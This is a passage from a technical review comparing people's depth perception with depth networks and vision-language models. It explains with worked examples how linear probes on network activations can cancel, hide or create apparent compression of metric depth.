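| The same, with the exponent | 0.985 | 0.807 |

The formula fits four numbers to only eight points, so part of its R² of 0.985 is guaranteed. Even if the shears had nothing to do with people's judgements, adding them would remove about a third of the error left by scale and shift, by fitting noise. They removed about 95% of it, cutting the unexplained share of the total variation from 0.285 to 0.015. That improvement is too large to be chance, so the shears describe a real pattern in the judgements.

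It is harder to say whether they describe the right shape. The half-split check guards against fitting the quirks of particular people, and the formula passes it almost perfectly, scoring 0.807 where the two halves agree with each other at 0.808. But both halves judged the same eight points in each image. A formula with eight free numbers per image could match every average judgement of one half exactly and also score 0.808, however wrong its predictions between the points. The check would be much stronger if the fit had used some of the points in each image and predicted the others. Kubota and Fukiage acknowledge that using eight points per image risks overfitting, and that the affine fit may hide more complicated distortions.

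In the last two rows of the table, where each picture has its own shears, adding the curve improves neither score. The exponent shows clear compression across the whole set of pictures, but eight points are too few to show whether depth is compressed in the same way within a single room.

The same caution applies to their finding about depth order. People put 25% of pairs of points in the wrong order, but their order disagreed with the fitted formula for only 3.5% of pairs. A positive scale, a shift and the exponent can't change which of two points is nearer, so within the formula only the shears can account for wrong orders. Kubota and Fukiage conclude that people perceive depth order almost correctly once affine distortion is removed. But they fitted the formula to those same judgements, so we should expect close agreement.

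### Do networks make human errors?

Kubota and Fukiage ran 64 depth networks on the same photographs. Thirty-one gave depths in metres, which allows a direct comparison. Most of the 31 had an exponent below 1, meaning they compressed depth, though less than people do. Most also placed points low in the picture slightly too near, but by much less than people did. Some networks trained on driving scenes had the opposite bias.

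Compression is surprising in a network trained on correct depths. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that texture and other cues are less reliable far away, which pushes the network's estimates towards depths typical of its training data. The choice of error measure could add to the compression, since measures based on logarithms or disparity penalise a one-metre mistake less at 10 m than at 2 m. Kubota and Fukiage didn't test these explanations against each other.

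The networks' detailed pattern of errors was much less similar to people's. For most networks, the partial correlation with people's judgements was about 0.15 to 0.2, and the highest was about 0.4, compared with 0.81 between groups of people. The 31 networks resembled one another more (0.42 on average) than they resembled people (0.19).

In the first study, whether better networks made more human-like errors depended on which errors were compared. Among the networks that estimated depth in metres, accuracy in metres had no clear relation to how human-like their raw errors were. But the networks with the lowest error after scale-and-shift alignment had more human-like scales, shifts and shears from picture to picture, and their leftover errors were more human-like too.

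A second study seems to contradict this. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, collected new judgements on indoor scenes and on 652 driving scenes from KITTI, another standard test set. They doubled the number of points to 16 per image and compared 69 networks. On both kinds of scene, the most human-like networks had middling accuracy. The most accurate networks made errors similar to each other's but not to people's.

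The results differ partly because the two studies compared different quantities. The later benchmark first aligns both human and network depth estimates to the true depths, image by image. This removes each image's scale and shift, two of the quantities on which more accurate networks had looked more human in the first study. What remains is closest to the first study's comparison of raw errors, where the trend was weak and Kubota and Fukiage had noticed a slight rise and fall.

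The correlation also depends on which networks are tested. Both collections include some that do badly indoors because they were trained only on driving scenes. If similarity to people rises as networks go from poor to decent and then levels off or falls, the correlation over the whole range can be positive even though the best networks are not the most humanlike. This explanation fits both studies. It also fits the weak correlation (0.28) between a network's similarity to people indoors and its similarity on the road, which would be odd if greater accuracy led networks towards a general human way of seeing depth.

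### Networks that estimate depth in metres

Alignment prevents these comparisons from measuring scale for many of the networks. Jiang and colleagues measured it directly in November 2026 by testing 11 recent models that give depth in metres on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They ran seven of the models both with and without the camera's true focal length. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best model failed on 7.7% of images, and the worst, run without the focal length, failed on 44%.

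Most failures were errors of scale. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied all the depths in each failed image by the single best factor, 98.3% of the failures disappeared. In 78.8% of failures, at least nine tenths of the pixels then fell within the factor of 1.25, and the researchers describe the structure of these images as intact.

A network can compress depth and still meet the standard for "intact" structure. Suppose a scene runs from 2 m to 8 m and a network compresses it with an exponent of 0.7. Scaled to be right at 4 m, the network puts the 8 m point at 6.5 m and the 2 m point at 2.5 m. Both are within a factor of 1.25, so the structure would count as intact. The average errors after scaling, about 5 to 7% for all but one of the models, suggest that any compression in the typical image is milder than in this example, but they don't rule out compression.

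The direction of the scale errors varied with the model and the dataset. Metric3D-v2 overestimated depth on the DIODE dataset by nearly half, with almost the same factor on every image. It failed on 99.9% of the images, but rescaling its depths by one constant would have corrected nearly all of the error. MoGe-2, another depth model, had almost no average bias on the same dataset when given the focal length. It still failed on 19% of the images, because it overestimated some and underestimated others. Signed errors are needed to distinguish Metric3D-v2's fixed distortion from MoGe-2's errors in both directions, because averaging unsigned errors would show only that both models were inaccurate.

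Much of the variation came from what was in the picture. In one dataset, a robot arm carried a camera along the same path past a table twice, once with objects on it and once without. On average, the 11 models failed on 49% of the empty-table images and 30% of the matching images with objects. They usually placed the empty table too far away. Adding objects reduced the estimated distances in every model, for the background as well as the objects. This is consistent with the models inferring scale from things of familiar size, but the objects also added texture and shape, and the recordings covered only six scenes.

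On four recordings of boards covered in printed posters, all 11 models made the opposite error, placing the surface too near, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. A poster can be any size, so it is a poor guide to distance. The posters may not be the only cause, because the plain boards were in separate recordings. But across all eight recordings of boards, the models made similar errors on the same scenes, with differences between recordings accounting for 84% of the variation in bias and differences between models for only 7%.

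So the error is systematic, but it varies too much for a user to measure it once and subtract it. Within a single recording, though, it can be nearly constant. *UniMetric* (2026) studies models that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several images. It reports that, on one driving sequence, multiplying all the depths by one shared factor raised the average share of pixels within the 1.25 limit from 0.9% to 85.2%.

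### Vision-language models asked for distances

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also report distances in metres. The strongest models' estimates are now fairly accurate but slightly low. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 23 models in photographic scans of real rooms and asked for distances between objects that never appeared together in one view. For 20 of the 23, the median answer was below the true distance.

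To check whether the models had missed something, Liu and colleagues also gave them the views that contained the relevant objects. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 84% of distances to within 25%, and GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 89%, up from about 70% when they explored on their own. Their median answers stayed at about 95% of the true distance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge metric scale. That is plausible, but the true distances run between the centres of objects, so a model that measured between their nearest visible surfaces would also underestimate them. The test also pools distances in all directions, so it can't distinguish uniform shrinking from compression in depth.

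Despite these errors, the answers were fairly consistent with each other. Some questions were logically linked, so the answer to one limited the possible answers to another. The commercial models broke at most 2.9% of the constraints between distance comparisons, but 10 to 37% of the constraints between questions that involved different imagined positions.

A model's distance estimates can also be consistent because it repeats similar answers across different questions. Bhat and Yamasaki (*Consistent Yet Wrong*, 2026) showed smaller and mostly older models the same two objects from several viewpoints and asked how far apart they were. The right answer is the same from every viewpoint, and many models did give similar answers each time, but they gave similar answers to other questions too. Qwen2-VL-7B gave its most common distance for 40% of all questions, and LLaVA-1.6 did so for 56%.

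A single multiplier per model should correct most of a consistent scale error. Bhat and Yamasaki fitted one for each model by least squares, and for most models it hardly helped. Qwen2-VL-7B's average error fell from 6.42 m to 5.89 m, while InternVL3-8B's rose from 6.22 m to 6.51 m, which is possible because the fit minimised squared error, not the average error reported here. VILA1.5-3B was the exception, improving from 15.14 m to 6.84 m. The other models' outputs are not well described as a distorted map, because much of the answer doesn't depend on the picture. A model that always answered "3 metres" would satisfy the triangle inequality, and its answers would be geometrically impossible only with five or more objects, because no five points in three-dimensional space are all the same distance apart.

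Supplying a known length does not solve the problem either. *Metric-Bench* (2026) gives models the sizes of a few objects in a picture, which in principle determines the scale. The models did comparatively well on depth and noticeably worse on distances between objects. Calculating the distance between two objects requires their directions as well as their depths, so an error in combining these would affect the result even if the scale were right.

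In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, tools that locate objects in three dimensions, estimate depth and compute distances by formula. Its score for absolute distance rose from 0.46 to 0.74. The score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that an answer meets. A model that halved every distance would score zero, but it would still compare distances correctly because halving preserves their order. Qwen3.5-4B scored only 39% on relative distance without tools, against 67% with them, so its errors without tools must go well beyond a wrong scale.

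## Which distortions a linear probe cancels and which it reveals

A linear probe does to activations what alignment does to a depth network's outputs. If the activation is a single number, training the probe finds the scale and shift that bring it closest to the true depth, which removes any error in either. If the activation has hundreds of numbers, the fit can undo much more than a wrong scale.

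### Why the stretch cancels

Let x be an object's true position, a column of three coordinates in a room, and let h be the network's activation, a column of n numbers. Suppose that the activation depends on the position as

h = Ax + b

The matrix A can stretch, squash, shear and rotate the room in any combination, and b adds a shift. Assume only that A loses no dimension, so that two different positions never produce the same activation. Then AᵀA has an inverse, and a researcher could choose the probe weights

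W = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

These weights undo A, because WA = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀA = I, the matrix that leaves every position unchanged. With an offset of −Wb, the probe's prediction is

x̂ = Wh − Wb = W(Ax + b) − Wb = x

A linear probe with no error therefore exists, so the probe that least squares finds must fit the training scenes exactly. It is also correct on new scenes, because its prediction is an affine function of x, and an affine function that is correct at four points in a room, not all in one plane, is correct everywhere. Whether A divides depth by two or by a thousand, W multiplies it by the same factor, so the size of the stretch doesn't affect the score.

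A linear probe cancels an invertible linear distortion even when its fit is imperfect. Suppose the activations are noisy and a probe scores 0.8. If an invertible matrix M stretches or shears all the activations, a probe with weights WM⁻¹ makes the same predictions from the new activations as a probe with weights W made from the old ones. The set of possible predictions is therefore unchanged, so least squares gives the same best fit and the score stays at 0.8.

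Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, regard this as a virtue. They prove that if two models with linear output layers give identical scores for every input, an invertible affine map connects their last-layer activations, provided those layers are the same size and neither has a redundant dimension. A probe for what a model encodes should give the same result for two such models. But the theorem also means that two models can behave identically and still store depth at different scales, which matters to anyone interested in distances.

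A linear probe can decode spatial relations from a language model even when the model's stored geometry isn't tidy. Tehenan and colleagues did this almost perfectly with a Llama 3.2 model. In a faithful copy of a room, the directions for "in front" and "behind" would be exact opposites. In the raw activations at layer 24, they were about 84° from opposite, but only 6° within the main directions of variation.

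### Three systems with the same score

Consider three toy systems. Each turns the true depth z into one activation, and then turns that activation into a reported depth.

| System | Activation | Report | Activations for 2, 4 and 6 m | Reported depths | Probe weight | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | z/2 | Twice the activation | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 m | 2 | 1 |
| Q | z/2 | The activation | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 m | 2 | 1 |
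| R | z | Half the activation | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 m | 1 | 1 |

All three give a perfect probe score, but only P reports true distances.

The probe's weight is no better a guide to a model's reports than its score. P and Q have the same weight but different reports, and R has a weight of 1, as if depth were undistorted, although its output stage halves every depth. The weight also depends on the units in which the model stores depth. If R stored depth in tenths of a metre and its output stage adjusted for this, the weight would be 0.1 and the reports would be the same.

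Comparing the reports with the truth identifies P. Separating Q from R requires testing the distances among the activations, or deliberately changing the activations, without refitting anything to the truth. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) includes a proof that linear CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are, ignores uniform scaling but generally changes under uneven stretching. Linear CKA could therefore detect a halved depth only if the activations also encoded sideways positions for comparison.

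### A bent depth scale

The proof covers only affine distortions. No linear probe can exactly undo a map that compresses far depths more than near ones, but it can come very close. Kubota and Fukiage fitted a curve with an exponent of 0.543 to people's depth judgements. Suppose a network stores each depth z from 1 to 10 m as s = z^0.543. Moving from 1 to 2 m then changes the activation by 0.46 units, but moving from 9 to 10 m changes it by only 0.19.

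For ten objects a metre apart, least squares gives ẑ = 3.67s − 3.37, with an R² of 0.98.

| True depth | Stored value | Decoded depth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.29 m | −0.71 m |
| 2 m | 1.46 | 1.97 m | −0.03 m |
| 4 m | 2.12 | 4.41 m | +0.41 m |
| 6 m | 2.65 | 6.33 m | +0.33 m |
| 8 m | 3.09 | 7.97 m | −0.03 m |
| 10 m | 3.49 | 9.43 m | −0.57 m |

The errors are too regular to be noise. Decoded depths are too near at both ends and too far in the middle, as they were for the square-root network after alignment. But these errors barely lower R². Hatfield's perspective formula, with nothing further away than 10 m, still gives an R² of 0.97 for the same ten objects. A wider range of depths doesn't make the distortion much easier to detect either, because the power law keeps R² above 0.96 however far the true depths extend, as long as they are evenly spread.

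In a real network, this bend would be easy to miss. The probe for the position of MolmoBot's target object left a quarter of the variation unexplained, and a bend like this would account for less than 2%. Averaging the errors over many objects at each depth could still reveal the bend, so a plot of error against depth is more useful here than a more precise R².

A nonlinear probe removes even the pattern. Raising s to the power 1.84 recovers the true depth exactly, but adding an s² term to a linear probe is enough in practice, since it decodes every depth to within about 2 cm. This quadratic probe is the next step up from a linear one in Lee and Kondor's scheme. They prove that if a family of probes has a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients and stays the same under any affine transformation of the activations, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Raising the degree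 makes it easier to find depths that a network stores nonlinearly, but harder to detect the nonlinearity.

### Lost dimensions and uneven precision

A probe does reveal a lost dimension. Suppose a network stores only the sum of an object's sideways position and its depth. A cup 1 m to the right at a depth of 4 m and a chair 3 m to the right at a depth of 2 m then produce the same activation, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can separate them. If sideways position and depth are independent and have equal variance, a linear probe gets an R² of 0.5 for each.

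*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) relies on this kind of failure. When a model misreads a chart, the error could arise in the image encoder or in the language model. Probing each layer for the coordinates of the data points helps show where the information is missing.

A linear probe can also score poorly when depth is present but encoded nonlinearly. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), linear probes recovered depth much less accurately from a vision-language model than from a separate image network, where the average error was 0.073 at the best layer. But a small nonlinear probe on the vision-language model's final layer had an average error of 0.074.

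Precision also affects the score. Suppose every activation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the ten objects at 1 to 10 m, a network that stores true depth gets an R² of about 0.97, and one that stores half the depth gets about 0.89, because the probe doubles the noise along with the depth. Compression can therefore show up as lost precision, but a network that stored true depth with twice the noise would also get 0.89, so the two can't be told apart by score.

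The same ambiguity applies to the bent scale. If every stored value were equally noisy, a flexible probe's errors would spread nearly three times as widely at 10 m as at 1 m, because the same amount of noise corresponds to more metres where the scale is compressed. A straight scale with more noise at far depths could produce the same spread.

### Training in one context and testing in another

A linear probe cancels a fixed distortion because the researcher fits the probe to it. If the distortion changes with the context, a single fit can't cancel it in every context. Suppose a network stores depths correctly in kitchens but halves them in corridors, with objects at 2, 4 and 6 m in each. A probe fitted only in kitchens would then read the corridor depths as 1, 2 and 3 m.

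| Probe trained in | Tested in | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | Kitchens | 1 |
| Corridors | Corridors | 1 |
| Kitchens | Corridors | −0.75 |
| Corridors | Kitchens | −6 |
| Both | Both | 0.56 |

A researcher who fitted a separate probe in each place would miss the distortion, which appears only when the same probe is used in both. A network that halved depth everywhere would score 1 in every row, so this test detects only distortion that varies from place to place.

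The two negative scores don't show that the decoded depths still correlate perfectly with the true ones and are wrong by a factor of exactly two. A researcher has to report the slope and offset of the decoded depths alongside R² to show this. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of an object and the robot's wrist, replaces extreme negative scores with −1 and marks them as floored. That makes results easier to display, but the corridor probe tested in kitchens would then look no better than one whose output was unrelated to depth.

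Kutluozen and colleagues ran a transfer test on DINOv3, a pretrained image network, using computer-drawn scenes of people and animals in two visual styles that shared an underlying layout. The decoded positions had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. The raw R² across styles fell as low as −58.8. When they used half the scenes in the new style to rescale the probe's output, R² rose to 0.16 in one transfer direction and 0.31 in the other.

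A wrong scale caused most of the failure, but not all of it, because the same kind of probe scored higher, at 0.82, within a style. The remaining loss could come from a change in the shape of the stored map or from less precise positions. The untrained network reached only 0.01 and 0.02 after rescaling, so training had produced some directions for position that worked in both styles.

A probe's score can also fall in a new context because the inputs carry less information, even if the network's map is no more distorted. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the best possible probe score can be calculated. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible score from the same inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the transformer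 was still using the available information about as well as before. A depth probe might likewise do badly on blank walls because the images contain little information about depth.

The same approach can follow one network over time. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) notes that a probe's performance depends partly on how it is fitted, and considers a readout that stays fixed while the network learns. If depth became compressed halfway through training, a fixed readout could reveal the change, but a probe refitted at every stage would cancel it.

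### Held-out regions

Leaving a region of space out of the training data is another way to stop the probe from adapting. In the network that stores depth as z^0.543, a linear probe trained only on objects at 1 to 5 m has an R² of 0.99 on those objects. On objects at 6 to 10 m its R² is 0.10, and it places the farthest one at 8 m. The same distortion lowered R² by only 0.02 when the probe was trained on objects at every depth. This test would still not detect uniform halving.

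Most data splits are less demanding. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* holds out whole robot episodes, which prevents nearly identical video frames from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the held-out episodes can cover the same positions as the training episodes. The chart-reading study holds out combinations of coordinates, so every horizontal and vertical position still appears in training. This tests whether a probe can combine the two coordinates, but doesn't require it to extrapolate beyond the training range.

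Failure in a held-out region has more than one explanation. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near each other. With a random split, the predictions reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and predictions from language model activations did better. But when Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, all of them did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places.

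A bent map could fail like this, but so could a representation that encodes only which country each place is in. Barenholtz found that predicting every place to be at its country's average position gave an R² of 0.96. This puts any two places in the same country zero kilometres apart, but it barely lowers R² because most of the variation in the coordinates is between countries. A high R² over the whole world is therefore weak evidence about distances within any one region.

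### Compression that comes from the probe

A probe can also create the appearance of compression where the network has none. Let ẑ be the decoded depth and e = z − ẑ the error. Least squares leaves e uncorrelated with ẑ, since otherwise rescaling the predictions would reduce the error further. It follows that

Cov(ẑ, z) = Cov(ẑ, ẑ + e) = Var(ẑ)

The slope of decoded depth against true depth is this covariance divided by the variance of the true depths:

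slope = Var(ẑ)/Var(z) = R²

Lee and Chen (2026) derive the same result for the general case with many inputs in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*. The result holds exactly on the training data and, if the training set is large enough, approximately on new data of the same kind.

Suppose that a network's stored depths are noisy but correctly proportioned, and a probe reads them with an R² of 0.75. The objects are 1 to 10 m away, with an average depth of 5.5 m. On average, the probe will place objects that are 10 m away at about 8.9 m, and objects that are 1 m away at about 2.1 m. A plot of the decoded positions would show a room compressed in depth by a quarter, but the compression comes from the noise and the fitting method.

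This effect is well known to researchers who estimate people's ages from brain scans. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, the predictions for participants aged 7 to 20 had an R² of 0.76 and a slope of 0.77. The two are nearly equal, as the rule for least squares requires, even though the model was more complicated. With that slope, the average prediction would be about 8.6 for 7-year-olds and 18.6 for 20-year-olds. This narrower range isn't taken as evidence that the brain compresses age.

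This shrinkage can look like the compression that people and depth networks show, so the slope of decoded against true depth is poor evidence for either. The shape of the errors is more useful. Under shrinkage, the error changes linearly with depth, with near objects decoded as too far away and far objects as too near, whereas the bend described earlier put both the nearest and farthest objects too near. Swapping the axes to plot true against decoded depth doesn't help, because least squares makes that slope 1 on the training data whatever the network stores.

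Some corrections add little error. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* limits how strongly the errors in predicted age correlate with true age, and in one test a limit of 0.3 raised the average error only from 5.31 to 5.35. Lee and Chen go further and force the slope to be exactly 1. Either method makes the predictions more suitable for later analysis, but a slope the researcher set to 1 is not evidence that the network's own scale is right.

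Predictions shrink less when the probe reads more activations. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) analyses the case where several noisy inputs carry the same signal. Under its simplifying assumptions, if the noise in each input is as large as the signal, predictions shrink by half with one input and by about 9% with ten. The predictions of a probe on hundreds of activations may therefore shrink very little if many of those activations carry depth with independent noise.

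A ridge penalty, however, shrinks the predictions further. With a penalty equal to the square of the weight, the weight for systems P and Q, which store 1, 2 and 3, falls from 2 to 1.33. The decoded depths are then 2.67, 4 and 5.33 m, and R² is 0.89. For system R, which stores 2, 4 and 6, the weight falls only from 1 to 0.89, and R² is 0.99.

The difference in scores under the penalty depends on the arbitrary units of the activations, because it penalises large weights and small activations need large weights. The difference therefore doesn't show which systems store half the depth. If a researcher first rescales every activation to the same spread, as is common practice, all three systems get the same score again.

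The choice of penalty can change a comparison considerably. With one fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues found an R² of 0.33 for object positions in an untrained DINOv3, whose activations vary less than the trained network's. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the R² rose to 0.66.

### Training on the truth or on the model's reports

A researcher can also train a probe to predict what the model reports instead of where things are. For P, Q and R, this probe again has an R² of 1, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. Its predictions now include the halving in Q and R, but comparing the reports directly with the truth reveals the same halving without a probe.

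Comparing a probe trained on the true depths with one trained on the model's reported depths is more informative when the model's errors vary. If the network that halves depths in corridors but not in kitchens reports whatever depth it stores, then over both places the probe trained on the true depths has an R² of 0.56, and the one trained on the reported depths has an R² of 1. The gap suggests that the activation carries the model's own estimate, including its mistakes. From the first result alone, a researcher might conclude that the network stores depth vaguely, when it actually stores a definite but partly wrong depth.

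A probe succeeds more easily when its target is the model's reports, especially near the end of a network, where the remaining layers compute the report from the same activations the probe reads. As with any probe, success doesn't prove that the output depends on the particular direction the probe found.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

A probe with enough capacity can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the usual check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the part-of-speech accuracy minus the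 control accuracy.

A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity made the probe much better at memorising but barely improved its accuracy on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units left real-task accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6.

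*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This total includes, directly or indirectly, the bits needed to describe the probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 163.

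This measure could in principle detect a bent depth scale, because a probe that straightens the bend should take more bits to describe than a linear one. It would not detect uniform halving, because a weight of 2 takes about as many bits to describe as a weight of 1.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts a probe seems likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether activations from a model's written reasoning can help it answer directly. Earlier and later steps succeed at different rates, so a probe could predict success just by recognising the step. One control therefore gives all activations from the same step the same random label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stayed at 50%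 while the real ones reached almost 100%.

A spatial probe can take an equivalent shortcut when objects have usual places. If cups are nearly always on the table, it can predict a cup's position by recognising the cup. Training a control probe to predict a random position assigned to each type of object would test for this, provided the same types appear in both the training and test scenes. Otherwise the control probe fails whatever its capacity, because it cannot predict the random positions.

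*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes the probed property. That is reasonable for P, Q and R, which all encode depth, but selectivity can't show that two of them give only half the true depth.

Garg proposes a different baseline, the score that simple features of the input reach on their own. Llama 2's activations predict the coordinates of places around the world well, but counts of short letter sequences in the places' names already give an R² of 0.61. Probes on Llama 2 closed 63 to 77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so spelling alone doesn't explain their success. For places in New York City, the baseline was 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, depending on the size of the model, so they aren't clear evidence of anything beyond the names.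 Height in the picture provides a similar baseline for a depth probe, because objects lower in a picture are usually nearer.

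## How the choice of target limits probes of 3D vision models

Researchers often probe 3D vision networks for quantities other than depth or position in metres, such as which way a surface faces or how the camera moved between two photographs. A probe can show accuracy only in the quantity it predicts, so a probe trained on any of these targets will miss some distortions, even if it scores highly.

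Suppose a network halves every distance in a photograph of a kitchen and triples every distance in a photograph of a hall. No single linear probe can recover metres in both pictures, as with the network that halved depths only in corridors. But a probe that predicts which of two objects is nearer can do perfectly, and so can one that predicts the angles of the walls, because neither quantity changes when a whole scene grows or shrinks. More generally, suppose a distortion g leaves a target T the same in every scene S:

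T(g(S)) = T(S)

A network that stores g(S) instead of S then has all the information a probe needs to predict T, even if g is different in every scene.

Whatever its target, a probe fitted to ground truth can often undo a distortion that is the same in every scene, so the choice of target matters most for distortions that vary between scenes. The table lists common targets, roughly in order of how much of a scene they determine.

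| Target | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Depth order | Anything that keeps nearer points nearer |
| Depth from 0 to 1 within an object | Moving the object in depth; making it thicker or flatter |
| Surface normals (the directions surfaces face) | Enlarging or shrinking the scene, or each separate object in it |
| Fundamental matrix | Any projective transformation, if the cameras change to match |
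| Camera rotation and direction of travel | Enlarging or shrinking the scene and the camera's movement together |
| Point positions in metres | None |

The order is only rough. Surface normals, for example, can change when depth stretches, although the fundamental matrix need not.

### Depth order, normalised depth and surface normals

Depth order is the least informative target for detecting metric distortion. A network that stored the square root of each depth would still order every pair of points correctly, so a perfect score would rule out little more than reversals in depth order.

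El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) used more demanding targets in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They trained nonlinear probes on frozen image networks to predict the depth and surface direction at every pixel. For photographs of single objects, they found that training on depth in metres worked poorly because the predictions settled near the object's average depth and lost its shape. They therefore rescaled each object's depths so that its nearest visible point was at 0 and its furthest at 1.

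This rescaling removes both distance and thickness. If a mug's nearest point is 1 m from the camera, its furthest visible point is at 1.10 m and its handle is at 1.03 m, the handle's normalised depth is 0.3. If a network put the mug's nearest point at 2 m and made the mug half as thick, the handle would be at 2.015 m and its normalised depth would still be 0.3. A good score therefore means that the network has not lost the relief of objects, but the network could still get their distance and thickness wrong, by a different amount in each picture.

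DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, gave the best results. Its decoded depths captured details as fine as a cow's ear. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, gave blurry depths that seemed to follow rough rules such as "floor pixels are close".

For indoor scenes, El Banani and colleagues kept depth in metres, from 0 to 10 m. They used the NYU photographs on which Kubota and Fukiage later tested people. With this target, a scale that varied unpredictably from picture to picture would have raised the probe's error. However, the photographs show ordinary rooms and were taken with one type of camera, so a probe could learn typical room depths from the training set. DINOv2's developers had also used NYU, among other datasets, to select the model's training images.

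Surface normals are sensitive to some stretching. If a wall runs 1 m further back for every metre to the right, its normal points 45° away from the camera's axis. If depths are halved and sideways positions stay the same, the wall runs back only half a metre per metre, and its normal is 27° off the axis. El Banani and colleagues scored normals by the share of pixels within 11.25°, 22.5° and 30° of the truth. The 18° error would fail only the 11.25° threshold.

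Stretching or compressing a room's depth would leave many of its surfaces facing the same way. In a box-shaped room photographed straight on, halving the depth leaves the floor facing up, the side walls facing sideways and the back wall facing the camera. These normals are also the easiest to guess. CLIP's normals looked blurry but right for rooms and were clearly wrong for objects, which people photograph from many angles. Normals on objects are therefore a better test for stretched depth than normals in rooms.

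Even perfect surface normals don't determine the distances between separate objects. A cup half the size at half the distance would produce the same image and the same normals, no matter how far behind it the wall was.

Networks that scored well on depth also tended to score well on normals, and the correlations among all the single-image tasks were above 0.82. But within DINOv2's results on NYU, the errors in depth and normals had a correlation of only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. A network's rank on one target is therefore a good guide to its rank on the other, but not to how accurate it will be on both targets in a given image.

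### The fundamental matrix

A 3D reconstruction network takes two or more photographs of a scene and computes depths, point positions or camera positions in a single pass. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) probed three such networks, DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 (DA3), for the fundamental matrix, which links matching points in two views. None of the three had learned to output this matrix.

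Suppose that the tip of a teapot's spout appears at some pixel in the first photograph. That pixel fixes a ray from the first camera, but not how far along the ray the spout is. From the second camera, the ray looks like a line, and the spout must appear somewhere on this line in the second photograph. The fundamental matrix F is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the line for every point in the first photograph. With x₁ and x₂ for the pixel coordinates of the spout in the two photographs, each with a 1 added as a third number,

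x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

For two identical cameras side by side and facing the same way, this equation reduces to v₂ = v₁, where v is the point's height in each image, so matching points are in the same row of pixels. The result contains neither the distance between the cameras nor their focal length, though both are needed to calculate depth from the shift between the images.

The ambiguity is in fact much wider. A camera turns a scene point X into a pixel by multiplying it by a 3 × 4 matrix P. Here X is the point's three coordinates with a 1 added as a fourth. For any invertible 4 × 4 matrix H,

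PX = (PH⁻¹)(HX)

For any projective transformation H, the true camera P viewing the true scene X produces the same pixel as an altered camera PH⁻¹ viewing a distorted scene HX. Applying the same H to both cameras leaves both photographs unchanged, so the fundamental matrix F is unchanged too.

Hatfield's model of human vision, for example, distorts a corridor so that nothing in it is further away than 10 m. A point on the right-hand wall moves from 10 m ahead and 1 m to the side to 5 m ahead and 0.5 m to the side. Two cameras 0.5 m apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, photograph the original and distorted corridors. For the distorted corridor, the centre of the second camera's image is shifted by 50 pixels.

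| Point on the wall | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| True: 1 m right, 10 m ahead | 100 | 50 |
| Distorted: 0.5 m right, 5 m ahead | 100 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| True: 1 m right, 30 m ahead | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Distorted: 0.25 m right, 7.5 m ahead | 33.3 | −33.3 + 50 = 16.7 |

The figures are horizontal pixel positions measured from the original image centre. They agree for every point in the corridor, so the fundamental matrix cannot distinguish straight walls from converging ones.

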